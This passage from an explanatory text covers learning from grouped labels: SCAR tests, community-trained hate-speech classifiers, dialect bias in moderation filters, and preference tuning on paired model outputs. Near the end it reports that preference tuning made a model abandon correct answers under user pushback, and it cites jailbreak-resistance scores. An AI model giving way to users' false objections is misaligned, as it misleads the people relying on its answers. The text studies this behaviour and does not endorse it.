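Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, developed a test of whether the caught violations are a random sample of all violations, an assumption known as SCAR. Suppose the day team has 1,000 chats and a known violation rate of 15%, and supervisors caught 120 of the 150 violations. The test trains a classifier to tell the 120 from the other 880, then adds the 30 of the 880 that most resemble the caught ones.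 It treats these 150 as the full set of violations. It then labels each of them at random with an 80% chance and measures how much the labelled ones differ from the full set. It repeats this random labelling 300 times and rejects SCAR if fewer than 5% of the random selections differ from the full set as much as the supervisors' selection does.

Teisseyre and colleagues compared four ways of measuring the difference. Two kept false alarms at or below 5% on all seven real datasets. Another was so sensitive to mistakes in the reconstructed set that it rejected SCAR every time on data about banknotes, although SCAR held. The measure they recommend, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, compares the two distributions one feature at a time. It detected a mild dependence of the chance of being labelled on a single feature in 24% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, it detected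 a mild dependence on a combination of features in only 6% of runs, hardly more often than a false alarm.

The test also requires the true violation rate. If the company thought the day team's rate was 25%, the test would add 130 chats instead of 30, and at least 100 of them would be compliant. The caught violations would then look unusual even if supervisors had caught them at random. Teisseyre and colleagues found that overestimating the rate very often caused too many false alarms, while underestimating it did less harm.

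Rebuilding the set of violations has a deeper problem if supervisors notice only blatant ones. The missed violations are then subtle and may read like ordinary chats, while the 30 chats that the test adds are the ones that look most blatant. The test therefore compares the caught violations with chats chosen because they resemble them. The proof that the ranking finds the most likely violations assumes SCAR.

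### Testing two features for independence

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* estimates violation rates from features that are independent within a class, and also gives a way to test that independence without labels. The test recovers the violations from the two groups and measures how strongly two features depend on each other among those violations. The measure uses kernels, functions that score how similar two items are, so it can detect any form of dependence, not only correlation.

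In simulations with rates of 80% and 20%, the test raised false alarms about 5% of the time. When the rates were known, it detected a weak correlation of 0.2 in 40% of runs with 500 items per group, and in almost all runs with 2,000. It also worked when the rates had to be estimated. In all these simulations, both groups drew on the same two classes, and the recovery step depends on this.

In the refund example, the two teams' violations differ. The greeting appears in 40% of one team's violations and 35% of the other's, and in each team it is independent of the marker. But of the "violations" that the formula recovers, 60% have the marker, 57.5% have the greeting and 25.8% have both, when independence would give 34.5%. With enough transcripts, the test would reject independence. A company that was certain the two features were unrelated could conclude that the teams differ in their habits.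 Usually it can't be certain, so it can't tell whether the features depend on each other or the classes differ between teams.

If the company doesn't know the rates, the test can pass even with the wrong ones. The greeting is also independent of the marker within team A's chats as a whole and within team B's, so rates of 100% and 0%, which fit any two groups, would pass too.

### A small labelled audit

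The company can check this directly with a random sample of labelled transcripts from both teams. It trains a classifier to tell A's confirmed violations from B's. If the classifier does better than chance on violations left out of training, violations don't look the same in both teams. The company then repeats the test on the compliant chats.

This exposes habits that the line test misses. The frequency of the greeting that rises in even steps still differs by five points among compliant chats. In the example where agents skip the check for half of all refund requests, 43% of A's compliant chats and 11% of B's contain a properly handled refund, so the classifier could easily tell the two groups apart.

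Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, turn this idea into a formal test. They train a classifier to tell two datasets apart and use its predictions to estimate how much items of the same class differ between them. They then shuffle the dataset names among the items of each class and recalculate the estimate many times. If violations look the same in both teams, and so do compliant chats, shuffling the team names within each class changes the estimate only by chance. A poor classifier makes the test miss more differences, but doesn't push the rate of false alarms above the chosen level.

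The test correctly found no difference within classes when pairs of photograph or product-review datasets differed only in how common each class was. When handwritten digits from one collection were compared with mixtures that included digits from another, the test soon detected that the same digits looked different, even though each digit was about equally common in both collections.

Their statistic averages the difference over the classes, weighting each class by how common it is in the second dataset. If team B is the second dataset, violations get only 10% of the weight. The refund company should test violations and compliant chats separately, because a combined test could easily miss a difference in how the teams break the rule.

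Violations are also harder to test than compliant chats because they are rarer. An audit of 50 chats from each team would contain about 35 compliant chats from A and 45 from B. If a greeting appeared in 70% of one team's compliant chats and 30% of the other's, the audit would detect the difference more than nine times in ten. But it would contain only about 15 violations from A and 5 from B, and would usually miss a difference of the same size between them. Finding 100 violations in team B would require labelling about 1,000 chats, and a company that had labelled that many might prefer to train a detector on them directly.

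Smaller differences between the teams take more chats to detect. If one team uses a greeting in 40% of its compliant chats and the other in 35%, detecting the difference takes about 1,500 compliant chats from each team. Differences in several habits are easier to detect when the habits are counted together. If the teams differ in ten habits, each appearing in 55% of one team's chats and 45% of the other's, checking one habit takes about 390 chats per team, while counting how many of the ten appear in each chat takes about 40. A classifier can learn to do this, but it needs extra labelled chats to learn which habits to count.

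The sample must be random. If the company used violations that supervisors had caught, it might find differences between the supervisors rather than between the teams. The people who label the chats also shouldn't know which team wrote them. If they judge team A's chats more strictly because of the team's reputation, A's confirmed violations will include borderline cases that they would have allowed in team B's.

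With enough labels, the company will almost certainly find some difference between two real teams, so it needs to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter. One benchmark is the AUC of 0.60 that a perfect violation detector reaches at telling these teams apart. The greeting, used in 70% of one team's chats and 30% of the other's, exceeds that benchmark, with an AUC of 0.70 among compliant chats alone.

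## What do classifiers trained on whole online communities flag?

Some online communities exist to break a rule that others enforce. A forum devoted to insulting fat people, for example, surely contains a larger share of hateful comments than the rest of its website. A classifier should easily learn to detect hateful comments by comparing the two, but it can also recognise where a comment came from by the interests, jokes and, often, dialect that a community's members share.

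### Labelling a whole subreddit as hateful

In *A Web of Hate*, Saleem, Dillon and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on whole communities from Reddit, a website divided into communities called subreddits. They wanted to avoid labelling comments by hand, partly because annotators of different races in an earlier study had agreed only 33% of the time about which tweets were racist. They chose three subreddits that were openly hostile to Black people, fat people and women, and labelled every comment in them as hateful. For harmless speech, they used 460,000 random comments from elsewhere on Reddit. These labels assume violation rates of 100% in the hostile subreddits and 0% in the random sample. Unlabelled comments from any two groups would be consistent with those rates.

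The classifiers were simple and used only information about which words a comment contained. After training on Reddit, they were also tested on comments from Voat, a Reddit competitor that had communities with the same names and themes, and from independent web forums hostile to Black people or women. The table shows the results for logistic regression, one of three standard methods that performed about equally well on Reddit. Guessing would score 0.50.

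| Target of the hostility | Hostile comments from Reddit | Accuracy on Reddit | Accuracy on Voat | Accuracy on a web forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 350,851 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Fat people | 1,577,681 | 0.79 | 0.81 | not tested |
| Women | 51,504 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

For comparison, Saleem and colleagues trained classifiers on comments selected by keyword, and these scored between 0.53 and 0.70 on Reddit. The test favoured the community-trained classifiers because the task was to identify which community a comment came from, and only they had been trained to do that.

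Subject matter alone doesn't explain the results. Saleem and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell each hostile subreddit from a supportive one on the same subject, such as FatPeopleHate from LoseIt, where people discuss losing weight. Those two subreddits shared 13 of their 15 most typical words, including "calorie", "diet" and "food". Accuracy across the three pairs was still between 0.78 and 0.85. But supportive and hostile forums also differ in ways other than hatefulness. People trying to lose weight presumably write more about their own meals and ask for more advice.

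When Saleem and colleagues trained the classifiers on one hostile subreddit and tested them on another, accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.60. The classifier trained on racist comments recognised only 26% of the comments from FatPeopleHate. Saleem and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs training data about the particular target, which is reasonable because people insult different groups in different words. The results also mean that the classifiers had learned little of what the three communities had in common, although all three were chosen for their contempt for a group of people.

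### What an accuracy of 0.8 measures

The test labels came from the same source as the training labels, so the scores measure how well a classifier recognises a community. If somebody in FatPeopleHate recommended a brand of running shoe and the classifier flagged the comment, that counted as a success.

If the classifiers used only hatefulness, their scores imply a minimum share of hateful comments. If the racist subreddit and the rest of Reddit differed only in how many of their comments were hateful, a perfect detector of hatefulness would reach an accuracy of 0.5 plus half the gap between the two rates. An accuracy of 0.81 would therefore require a gap of at least 62 percentage points, and the 0.85 for FatPeopleHate and LoseIt would require at least 70. Forums devoted to insults may well be that hateful, but Saleem and colleagues report no count. If only half of the racist subreddit's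 comments were hateful, hatefulness alone could bring the accuracy to no more than 0.75, and the rest would have to come from differences in how people write when they aren't being hateful. The term for those differences usually has the largest weight in the three-term decomposition.

Saleem and colleagues anticipated the objection that a hateful community's language isn't the same as hateful language. Their main defence is the sociolinguistic view that a community forms around a shared way of speaking, which they say makes the speech of people who gather to degrade a group a legitimate definition of hateful speech. They accept that some comments in these subreddits are harmless chatter, but argue that hand labels contain errors too and that nobody could label over a million comments by hand. They also report that their classifiers flagged fewer comments from outside the hostile communities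 than the keyword classifiers did, relative to the number caught from inside. But a classifier that had learned only a community's jargon would also do well on that measure.

Saleem and colleagues don't hold to the sociolinguistic defence when they examine the errors of the classifier for the racist subreddit. That defence would make community membership the right thing to test, so any comment from the subreddit would count as hateful and the classifier would be wrong to pass it. Most of the comments it passed were harmless, such as one marvelling that the website Digg still existed. Saleem and colleagues say the classifier was right to pass these, and that its true performance is probably better than its score. They are judging comments one at a time, by a standard that the training labels didn't contain.

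A few of the missed comments were plainly racist, including a flat statement that Black people are terrible, and others insulted a different group. Some of the comments from elsewhere on Reddit that counted as wrongly flagged really were racist, but more were harmless. Saleem and colleagues attribute these false alarms to off-topic banter in the training data. This is fairly direct evidence that the classifier had learned some of the community's habits along with its racism.

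This analysis leaves out the most informative comments, which are the harmless ones that the classifier flagged in the racist subreddit. Flagging them counts as correct, so they aren't among the errors. Saleem and colleagues looked at correctly flagged comments that the keyword classifiers had missed, and found many that expressed hatred without using slurs. They don't say how many others were harmless, which they could have found out by reading a few hundred flagged comments without knowing where they came from.

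False alarms would also matter more in practice than in the test. The classifier for the racist subreddit caught 73% of its comments and flagged about 11% of random ones. Half of the test comments came from the subreddit, so 87% of the flagged comments came from there. With 100 random comments for every one from the subreddit, that share would fall to about 6%. Saleem and colleagues report that preliminary results at such ratios were similar to those on the balanced test, but the share could not have stayed near 87% unless the classifier flagged a much smaller share of random comments.

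### Testing against moderators' decisions

In *The bag of communities*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2017) also learned from whole communities, but they tried to predict abuse in a community outside their sources. They used nine communities from 4chan, Reddit, Voat and MetaFilter. According to Georgia Tech, where the team was based, five were full of abuse and four were supportive. The abusive ones included 4chan, a loosely moderated message board, and the supportive ones included MetaFilter, a heavily moderated discussion site. The method measures how similar a new post is to each community's posts. A post that resembles 4chan more than MetaFilter is more likely to be abusive.

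Without any labelled examples from the new community, the method was about 75% accurate. A second version was also trained on posts judged by the new community's moderators, and reached 91.18% accuracy after 100,000 of them. Both versions did better than a model trained only on the new community's own data.

The 75% is better evidence than the scores in *A Web of Hate* that comparing communities can teach a classifier something about a rule. A classifier that had learned only the favourite subjects of nine communities would have little to use in a tenth. Using several communities on each side probably helps, because a joke popular in one abusive community may be unknown in the other four. But a habit that all five share, such as swearing among friends, would still look like abuse to the classifier.

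The improvement from 75% to 91% came from individual labels. Chandrasekharan explained that these let the model learn which comments a particular site removes and how tolerant its moderators are. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018), which used individual labels throughout, found that communities differ a great deal in this respect. The researchers collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits had removed over ten months. They trained a classifier for each subreddit to predict removals, then ran all 100 classifiers on the collected comments to see which ones each would remove.

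Some rules applied almost everywhere, including those against personal attacks, racism, homophobia and criticising the moderators. Other rules applied only in certain groups of subreddits, some of which removed comments that only said thanks. A few applied in just one subreddit, such as AskScience, where moderators removed comments that explained new discoveries with high-school science. A learner that compares 4chan with MetaFilter could pick up the rules that apply almost everywhere, but it couldn't learn from that comparison that saying only "thank you" breaks a rule in some other communities.

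Removals are also imperfect labels, because they reflect only what moderators caught and chose to act on. But each removal labels a single comment, so two comments from the same community can have different labels.

### Reclaimed words

Members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group among themselves to show pride or friendship. A classifier that has learned the vocabulary of hateful people is likely to flag these uses. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), two of whom had worked on *A Web of Hate*, studied this problem in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*. They used 39,811 Reddit comments that each contained a slur, which people had labelled individually rather than by community. About half of the comments were derogatory, only 553 were reclaimed uses, and most of the rest mentioned the slur without endorsing it.

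They trained BERT, a language model that takes word order into account, to recognise the derogatory comments, then trained it again with the subreddit's name added to each comment. They also tested Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw.

| Classifier | Derogatory comments flagged | Reclaimed uses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 70.8% | 53.2% |
| BERT with the comment only | 88.1% | 47.2% |
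| BERT with the comment and the subreddit's name | 88.1% | 39.6% |

The subreddit's name reduced false alarms on reclaimed uses from 47.2% to 39.6% without letting more derogatory comments through, but this is a small drop of about 42 comments. Across the whole collection, the name changed BERT's classification of 6% of comments, correcting 1,364 errors and creating 1,067 new ones. Most of the corrections were derogatory comments caught in hostile subreddits or harmless comments cleared in supportive ones. The same reliance on a community's reputation would lead BERT to miss a real insult in a supportive subreddit.

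Knowing the community helped here because every comment also had its own label, so BERT could learn how strongly the community's name predicted that label. *A Web of Hate* labeled comments by community, so its training data had no comments from a hostile subreddit that were labeled harmless.

Labelling messages individually hasn't solved the problem either. The HateCheck test (2021) contains hateful and harmless sentences that share the same slur or swear word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts that four systems classified only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs correctly, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. The paper suggests that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few harmless slurs. It also tests five open systems in eleven languages on similar contrasting cases. In 51 of the 55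 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at separating harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar.

Commercial moderation services also rely heavily on single words. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries in 2024 to services from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found that the services often treat the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, an even mix of hateful and harmless ones. The services also flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech. But they missed much of the hate speech that had no telltale words. On a collection of mostly indirect, machine-written statements, Jigsaw's Perspective flagged 1% of the harmless ones but missed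 75% of the hateful ones.

Perspective is now being retired, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the affected community had judged each post, and by majority verdict 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. The systems' agreement with these verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 overall. It was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system did worse than chance.

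One of the moderation systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one, so it was evidently reacting to the word itself. Its developers designed it for conversations with chatbots rather than social media posts, which may explain part of this. The general-purpose models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are about two years old, and newer ones may do better.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. This improved four of the six systems that could take such instructions and made the other two worse. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most, but mainly because it became more lenient. Its average estimate of how likely a post was to break the policy fell by 13 points for reclaimed uses and by 6 points for derogatory ones. The definitions clarified what the systems should look for, but the systems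 still had trouble recognising it.

### Dialect

A dialect is harder to separate from a rule than a single word is. Like the greeting "Hey there", a dialect can lead a group classifier to rank harmless posts above abusive ones. Ballpark learning picked up regional slang from tweets in the same way.

Labelling each post does not always prevent this, even though annotators can mark a harmless post as harmless whatever its dialect. Two studies from 2019, which Sabadin and colleagues summarise, found that hate-speech classifiers trained on individual labels penalised African American English. In Sap and colleagues' study, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets, and all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English than for standard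 American English.

Some of the bias came from the annotators. In Sap and colleagues' study, annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. Even a small bias can have a large effect when abuse is rare. Suppose 5% of posts in every dialect are abusive, but annotators also mark 10% of the harmless posts in one dialect as abusive. Then 14.5% of posts in that dialect are labeled abusive, compared with 5% in the others, and a classifier that fits the labels perfectly will flag posts in that dialect almost three times as often.

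The choice of examples can have the same effect even if every label is right. Hartmann and colleagues mention a well-known collection of hateful tweets in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on these tweets can do well by recognising how one person writes. Kurrek and colleagues cite a study of this collection in which "football" and "commentator" were strongly associated with hatred. Each tweet in such data has its own label, but the labels nearly coincide with a group, so a classifier can learn to recognise the group instead of the hatred, much as one trained on whole subreddits can.

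Recent audits still find this problem. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier trained on individually labelled comments, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. For hatred of a particular identity, the averages were 0.046 and 0.005, about a ninefold difference.

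These figures probably reflect more than dialect. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, and the dialect labels were another model's estimates. The two sets may also differ in subject and in how much people swear. The median toxicity score for African American English was only about 0.05, so a minority of tweets with high scores produced most of the difference. An audit that compares two groups of speakers has the same difficulty as a learner that compares two groups of rule-breakers, because the groups may differ in ways other than the one being studied.

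Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, avoided this difficulty by putting the same content into different dialects. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 requests to an image generator, about half of them harmful, in each of five dialects, then ran the requests through three safety filters. The table shows how many harmless requests NSFW-T, an open-source filter, wrongly blocked, and how many harmful requests the other two caught.

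| Dialect | Harmless requests blocked by NSFW-T | Harmful requests caught by LatentGuard | Harmful requests caught by OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

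One harmless request described a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. NSFW-T gave it a toxicity score of 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. Kim and colleagues checked whether the filter was reacting to unusual text in general. They added enough typing errors to the standard English requests to move them as far from the originals as the African American English versions were, as measured by another model. With the errors added, the share of harmless requests that NSFW-T blocked changed by less than half a percentage point.

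The filters erred in different directions. NSFW-T blocked fewer harmless requests in Jamaican English than in standard English, and OpenAI's service caught fewer harmful requests in most of the dialects. One filter may therefore block a dialect speaker's harmless messages, while another gives that speaker less protection.

The rewritten requests may not sound like real speakers, because no native speakers wrote or checked them. They also tend to be more casual, using phrases such as "and stuff", so some of the effect could come from informality. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) raises a similar concern about a collection of paired tweets used in earlier audits. The instructions for translating those tweets from African American English into standard English led translators to change the vocabulary and formality too.

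Kim and colleagues also trained a filter to find out where the bias comes from. When they trained it only on standard English, the share of harmless requests it blocked differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points between standard English and the other dialects, though this gap varied widely from run to run. The gap almost disappeared when 1% of the training requests, about 40, were in other dialects. This suggests that the filter had been classifying unfamiliar ways of writing as harmful, and that a few examples were enough to correct this.

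However, the test was easy because the harmful requests came from one collection and the harmless ones from photo captions in another. The filter could have reached its near-perfect accuracy by telling the two collections apart, much as Saleem and colleagues' classifiers could tell subreddits apart. A filter for real requests can't rely on that difference and may need more examples of each dialect.

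Dialect can also make a system less strict. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that two open language models refused less often when a request was in African American or Singaporean English, but more often when the user claimed to be Black. They also cite research showing that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from language models' training text, and that the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections.

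The same bias appears later in training, in the reward models that developers use to score a language model's answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often for texts in African American English. The reward models also often scored these texts lower than their mainstream English counterparts, so a language model trained to earn high scores could learn to avoid the dialect.

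## What happens when the two groups are outputs of language models?

An online community has its own slang and subjects, which a learner can't change. With language models, a developer can create the two groups by using two prompts or two models, and can give both the same questions. This removes differences in subject, such as the one between a dieting subreddit and the rest of Reddit. But the responses may still differ in length, layout and tone, as well as in how good or harmless they are.

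For each question, the developer takes one response from each group, labels the one from the better group "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trains a model to favour the chosen one. Training on such pairs is called *preference tuning*. Usually a person or a strong model judges each pair, but the methods below label responses only by which prompt or model produced them.

### Asking for harmless and harmful answers

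Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, created both groups with the same model, an early 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. They took about 40,000 conversations, many of them offensive, and had the model write the assistant's next reply twice. One prompt included a description in parentheses of the reply as harmless, and the other described it as harmful. They labelled the reply from the "harmless" prompt as better without checking it. They used these pairs to train a second model to score replies, then used reinforcement learning to push the original model towards replies with high scores.

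Yang and colleagues had two rules for writing the prompts. The prompts should produce replies that differ as much as possible in harmfulness, and their wording should otherwise be as similar as possible, so that the replies differ little in other ways. They found that the second rule often deserved more attention. It is meant to ensure that the two groups share class-conditionals, but similar prompts don't guarantee similar replies. In one of their examples, the harmful reply cheerfully encourages the user to make an unfounded accusation and ends with an exclamation mark, while the harmless one is longer and more sober, so a scoring model could learn to judge tone instead of harm.

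The main alternative to RLCD had the model write two replies to one neutral prompt and then judge which was better. People compared the two methods' final models on 200 conversations, dividing nine points between them. For harmlessness, RLCD scored 5.62 and the alternative 3.38. GPT-4 preferred RLCD's reply in 84.8% of 1,000 comparisons. A model trained only to imitate the replies to the "harmless" prompt did about as well as RLCD in the human comparison (4.49 against 4.51), but GPT-4 preferred RLCD 69.7% of the time.

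The prompt labels helped because the small model was better at writing a harmful reply on request than at recognising one. When Yang and colleagues kept the same pairs but let the model relabel them, GPT-4 preferred the version trained on the prompt labels in 86.0% of comparisons. This fell to 54.6% when a 30-billion-parameter model wrote and relabelled the pairs. Today's models are far better at judging replies, so the advantage of prompt labels has probably shrunk further.

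Yang and colleagues also tested the scoring model on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled for harmlessness. Its choices matched theirs 52.4% of the time, or 55.9% when the larger model had written its training pairs. The rival's scoring models did worse than chance, and the human labels contain errors. Still, the scoring model learned to separate the two prompts' replies but barely did better than chance at picking the reply that people consider less harmful, so much of what it learned probably has little to do with harm.

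### Preferring a larger model's answers wholesale

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used two models instead of two prompts. They gave about 265,000 questions to two versions of Qwen 2.5, one with 3 billion parameters (3B) and one with 1.5B, and labelled every response from the larger model as chosen. They then used these pairs to tune an unfinished 8B version of Tülu 3, a leading open model. For this step, Tülu 3's developers had collected responses from models as large as 72B and had GPT-4o judge them, at a cost of roughly $10,000. The table gives average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

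| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, source of the rejected responses | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, source of the chosen responses | 57.5 |
| The 8B model before tuning | 57.2 |
| The 8B model tuned on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 |
| The 8B model tuned on Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 |

The 8B model ended up about six points above the better of its two teachers. Pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B versions also raised its score, to 59.3, although the 1.5B model was 11 points worse than the 8B model before this training.

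Geng and colleagues also trained models to imitate the chosen responses. This helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the one being trained, and imitating the 72B model's responses helped less than preference tuning that favored the 3B model's. In an earlier experiment, they took a public collection of response pairs and removed every response from a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Imitating the remaining chosen responses lowered an 8B Llama model's score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while preference tuning on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

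The labels were often wrong for individual pairs, since a larger model doesn't always give the better answer. GPT-4o's labels for pairs of 3B and 1.5B responses matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time. Tuning on GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from tuning on the size-based labels.

The gap between the groups mattered here too. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of the seven Qwen 2.5 sizes and had GPT-4o rate each model's responses from 1 to 5. The tuned model's score rose with the difference between the pair's ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tuning on two of the pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. Geng and colleagues suggest this happened because the tuning made the model less likely to give answers much better than those it already gave.

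### Three bold sections against two

The next experiment used a trivial feature, the number of sections with bold headings, instead of quality. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 of these sections per answer. Geng and colleagues then trained copies of it on answers with set numbers of sections.

| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
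| Prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 sections to another with 3 | 6.1 |
| Imitate answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |

The model in the first row learned to turn nearly every word into a heading, although no answer in its training data had more than three sections. The same method made an 8B model better at mathematics than its teachers.

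The reason lies in what preference tuning optimises. Geng and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, compared with the model's starting point. Let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected sources produce a response y. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out that the reward that best explains the labels is then the logarithm of p_C(y)/p_R(y). This is the ratio that the best group classifier uses. With unlimited data and training, the tuned model would therefore produce each response with a probability proportional to

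(probability before tuning) × (p_C(y)/p_R(y))^(1/β)

where β is a setting that limits how far the model may move. Imitation would stop at p_C. This formula has no such stopping point, and with a small β it multiplies the model's old habits by a high power of the difference between the sources.

Suppose the refund company tunes a support model to prefer team B's replies to team A's, with both teams answering the same customers. B's and A's rates are the same as before, 10% and 30% for premature offers and 30% and 70% for "Hey there". Before tuning, the model makes premature offers in 20% of chats and uses the greeting in half. If the two features are unrelated, the formula gives these results:

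| | Before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature refund offers | 20% | 6% | 1.7% |
| "Hey there" | 50% | 16% | 3.3% |

The model ends up with fewer violations than the better team, as the company wanted. It also nearly stops producing "Hey there", even though nobody forbade that phrase.

### The theorem behind delta learning

Geng and colleagues proved that learning from two weak teachers can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each model, like the true rule, is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and it answers yes or no depending on which side of a boundary the input falls. A model's accuracy depends only on its angle to the true rule, so 0° means 100% accuracy and 90° means 50%. Two teachers label random inputs, and the student is trained to favour the better teacher's label over the worse one's.

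When the teachers agree, their labels cancel out. Averaged over all inputs, each training step moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length one. Part of this difference lies along the true rule, and it points the right way whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however bad both are. The rest consists of the teachers' errors. Let α be the cosine of a model's angle to the true rule, with α_0 for the student and α_C and α_R for the better and worse teachers. The student improves, at least at first, if

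(α_C − α_R)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × (overlap between the student's errors and the errors in the teachers' difference)

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that at least nine in ten pairs of teachers would help a student that is 80% accurate if the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate and the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

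The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. In this example, the part of the teachers' difference that lies along the true rule has a length of 0.28, while the part made up of their errors has a length of about 1.25. With perpendicular errors, the student's accuracy can rise from 80% to at most about 80.2%, and it would fall to about 57% if training continued indefinitely. Geng and colleagues therefore describe a sweet spot at which training should stop. The theorem explains how a student can become more accurate than both teachers, but it doesn't explain a language model's six-point gain.

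The proof also draws the teachers at random. Real language models learn from similar text, so their errors probably overlap more than those of randomly drawn teachers. The "true rule" in the proof can be any direction, so if it stood for the number of bold sections, the same argument would guarantee more bold sections.

### When the better model breaks the rule more often

A larger model is better on average, but it may be worse at following a particular rule. Geng and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Higher scores are safer, and the 8B model averaged 90.1 before tuning.

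| Pair | Score of the chosen model | Score of the rejected model | Score of the 8B model after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |

The first pair, which gave the best general results, lowered the score the most here. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the chosen Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the rejected one. The company makes the same kind of mistake when it ranks its teams in the wrong order for this rule. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the chosen Llama model is harder to jailbreak than the rejected one, and that pair still lowered the score by eight points. Tülu 3's own pairs lowered it to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues think the questions that all these datasets share may be partly responsible for the drops.

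Blank and colleagues found a clearer case of an unwanted trait carried over from the chosen model. They asked models factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected, for example by insisting that the answer was wrong. They counted how often each model switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, did so 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% afterwards. In about half of the pairs used for tuning, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger Qwen3 model switches to a wrong answer 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

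The model gave in 35% of the time when Blank and colleagues tuned it on those pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when they swapped the labels. They then trained 15 models on pairs from different teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the tuned models gave in, as expected if tuning follows p_C/p_R. Imitating the chosen responses produced less than half of the increase.

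The training data contained no example of a model giving in. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and in just 11 did the user correct a fact, typically to point out something an earlier answer had missed. In those 11, both responses did as the user asked. A company that read every transcript for habits like "Hey there" would not have found this one. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method linked to the behaviour had little effect. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

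### Later uses and a failed replication

Delta learning was soon used in large-scale training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on that model, describes tuning a model that reasons step by step on pairs of responses from the same two sizes of Qwen3. On ten of eleven tests, the tuned model beat one trained to imitate the chosen responses. Imitation made the starting model worse, probably because that model had already learned from better data. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that training a model to prefer a 7B model's mathematical reasoning to a 3B model's could improve it, while one round of imitating the 7B model made it worse.

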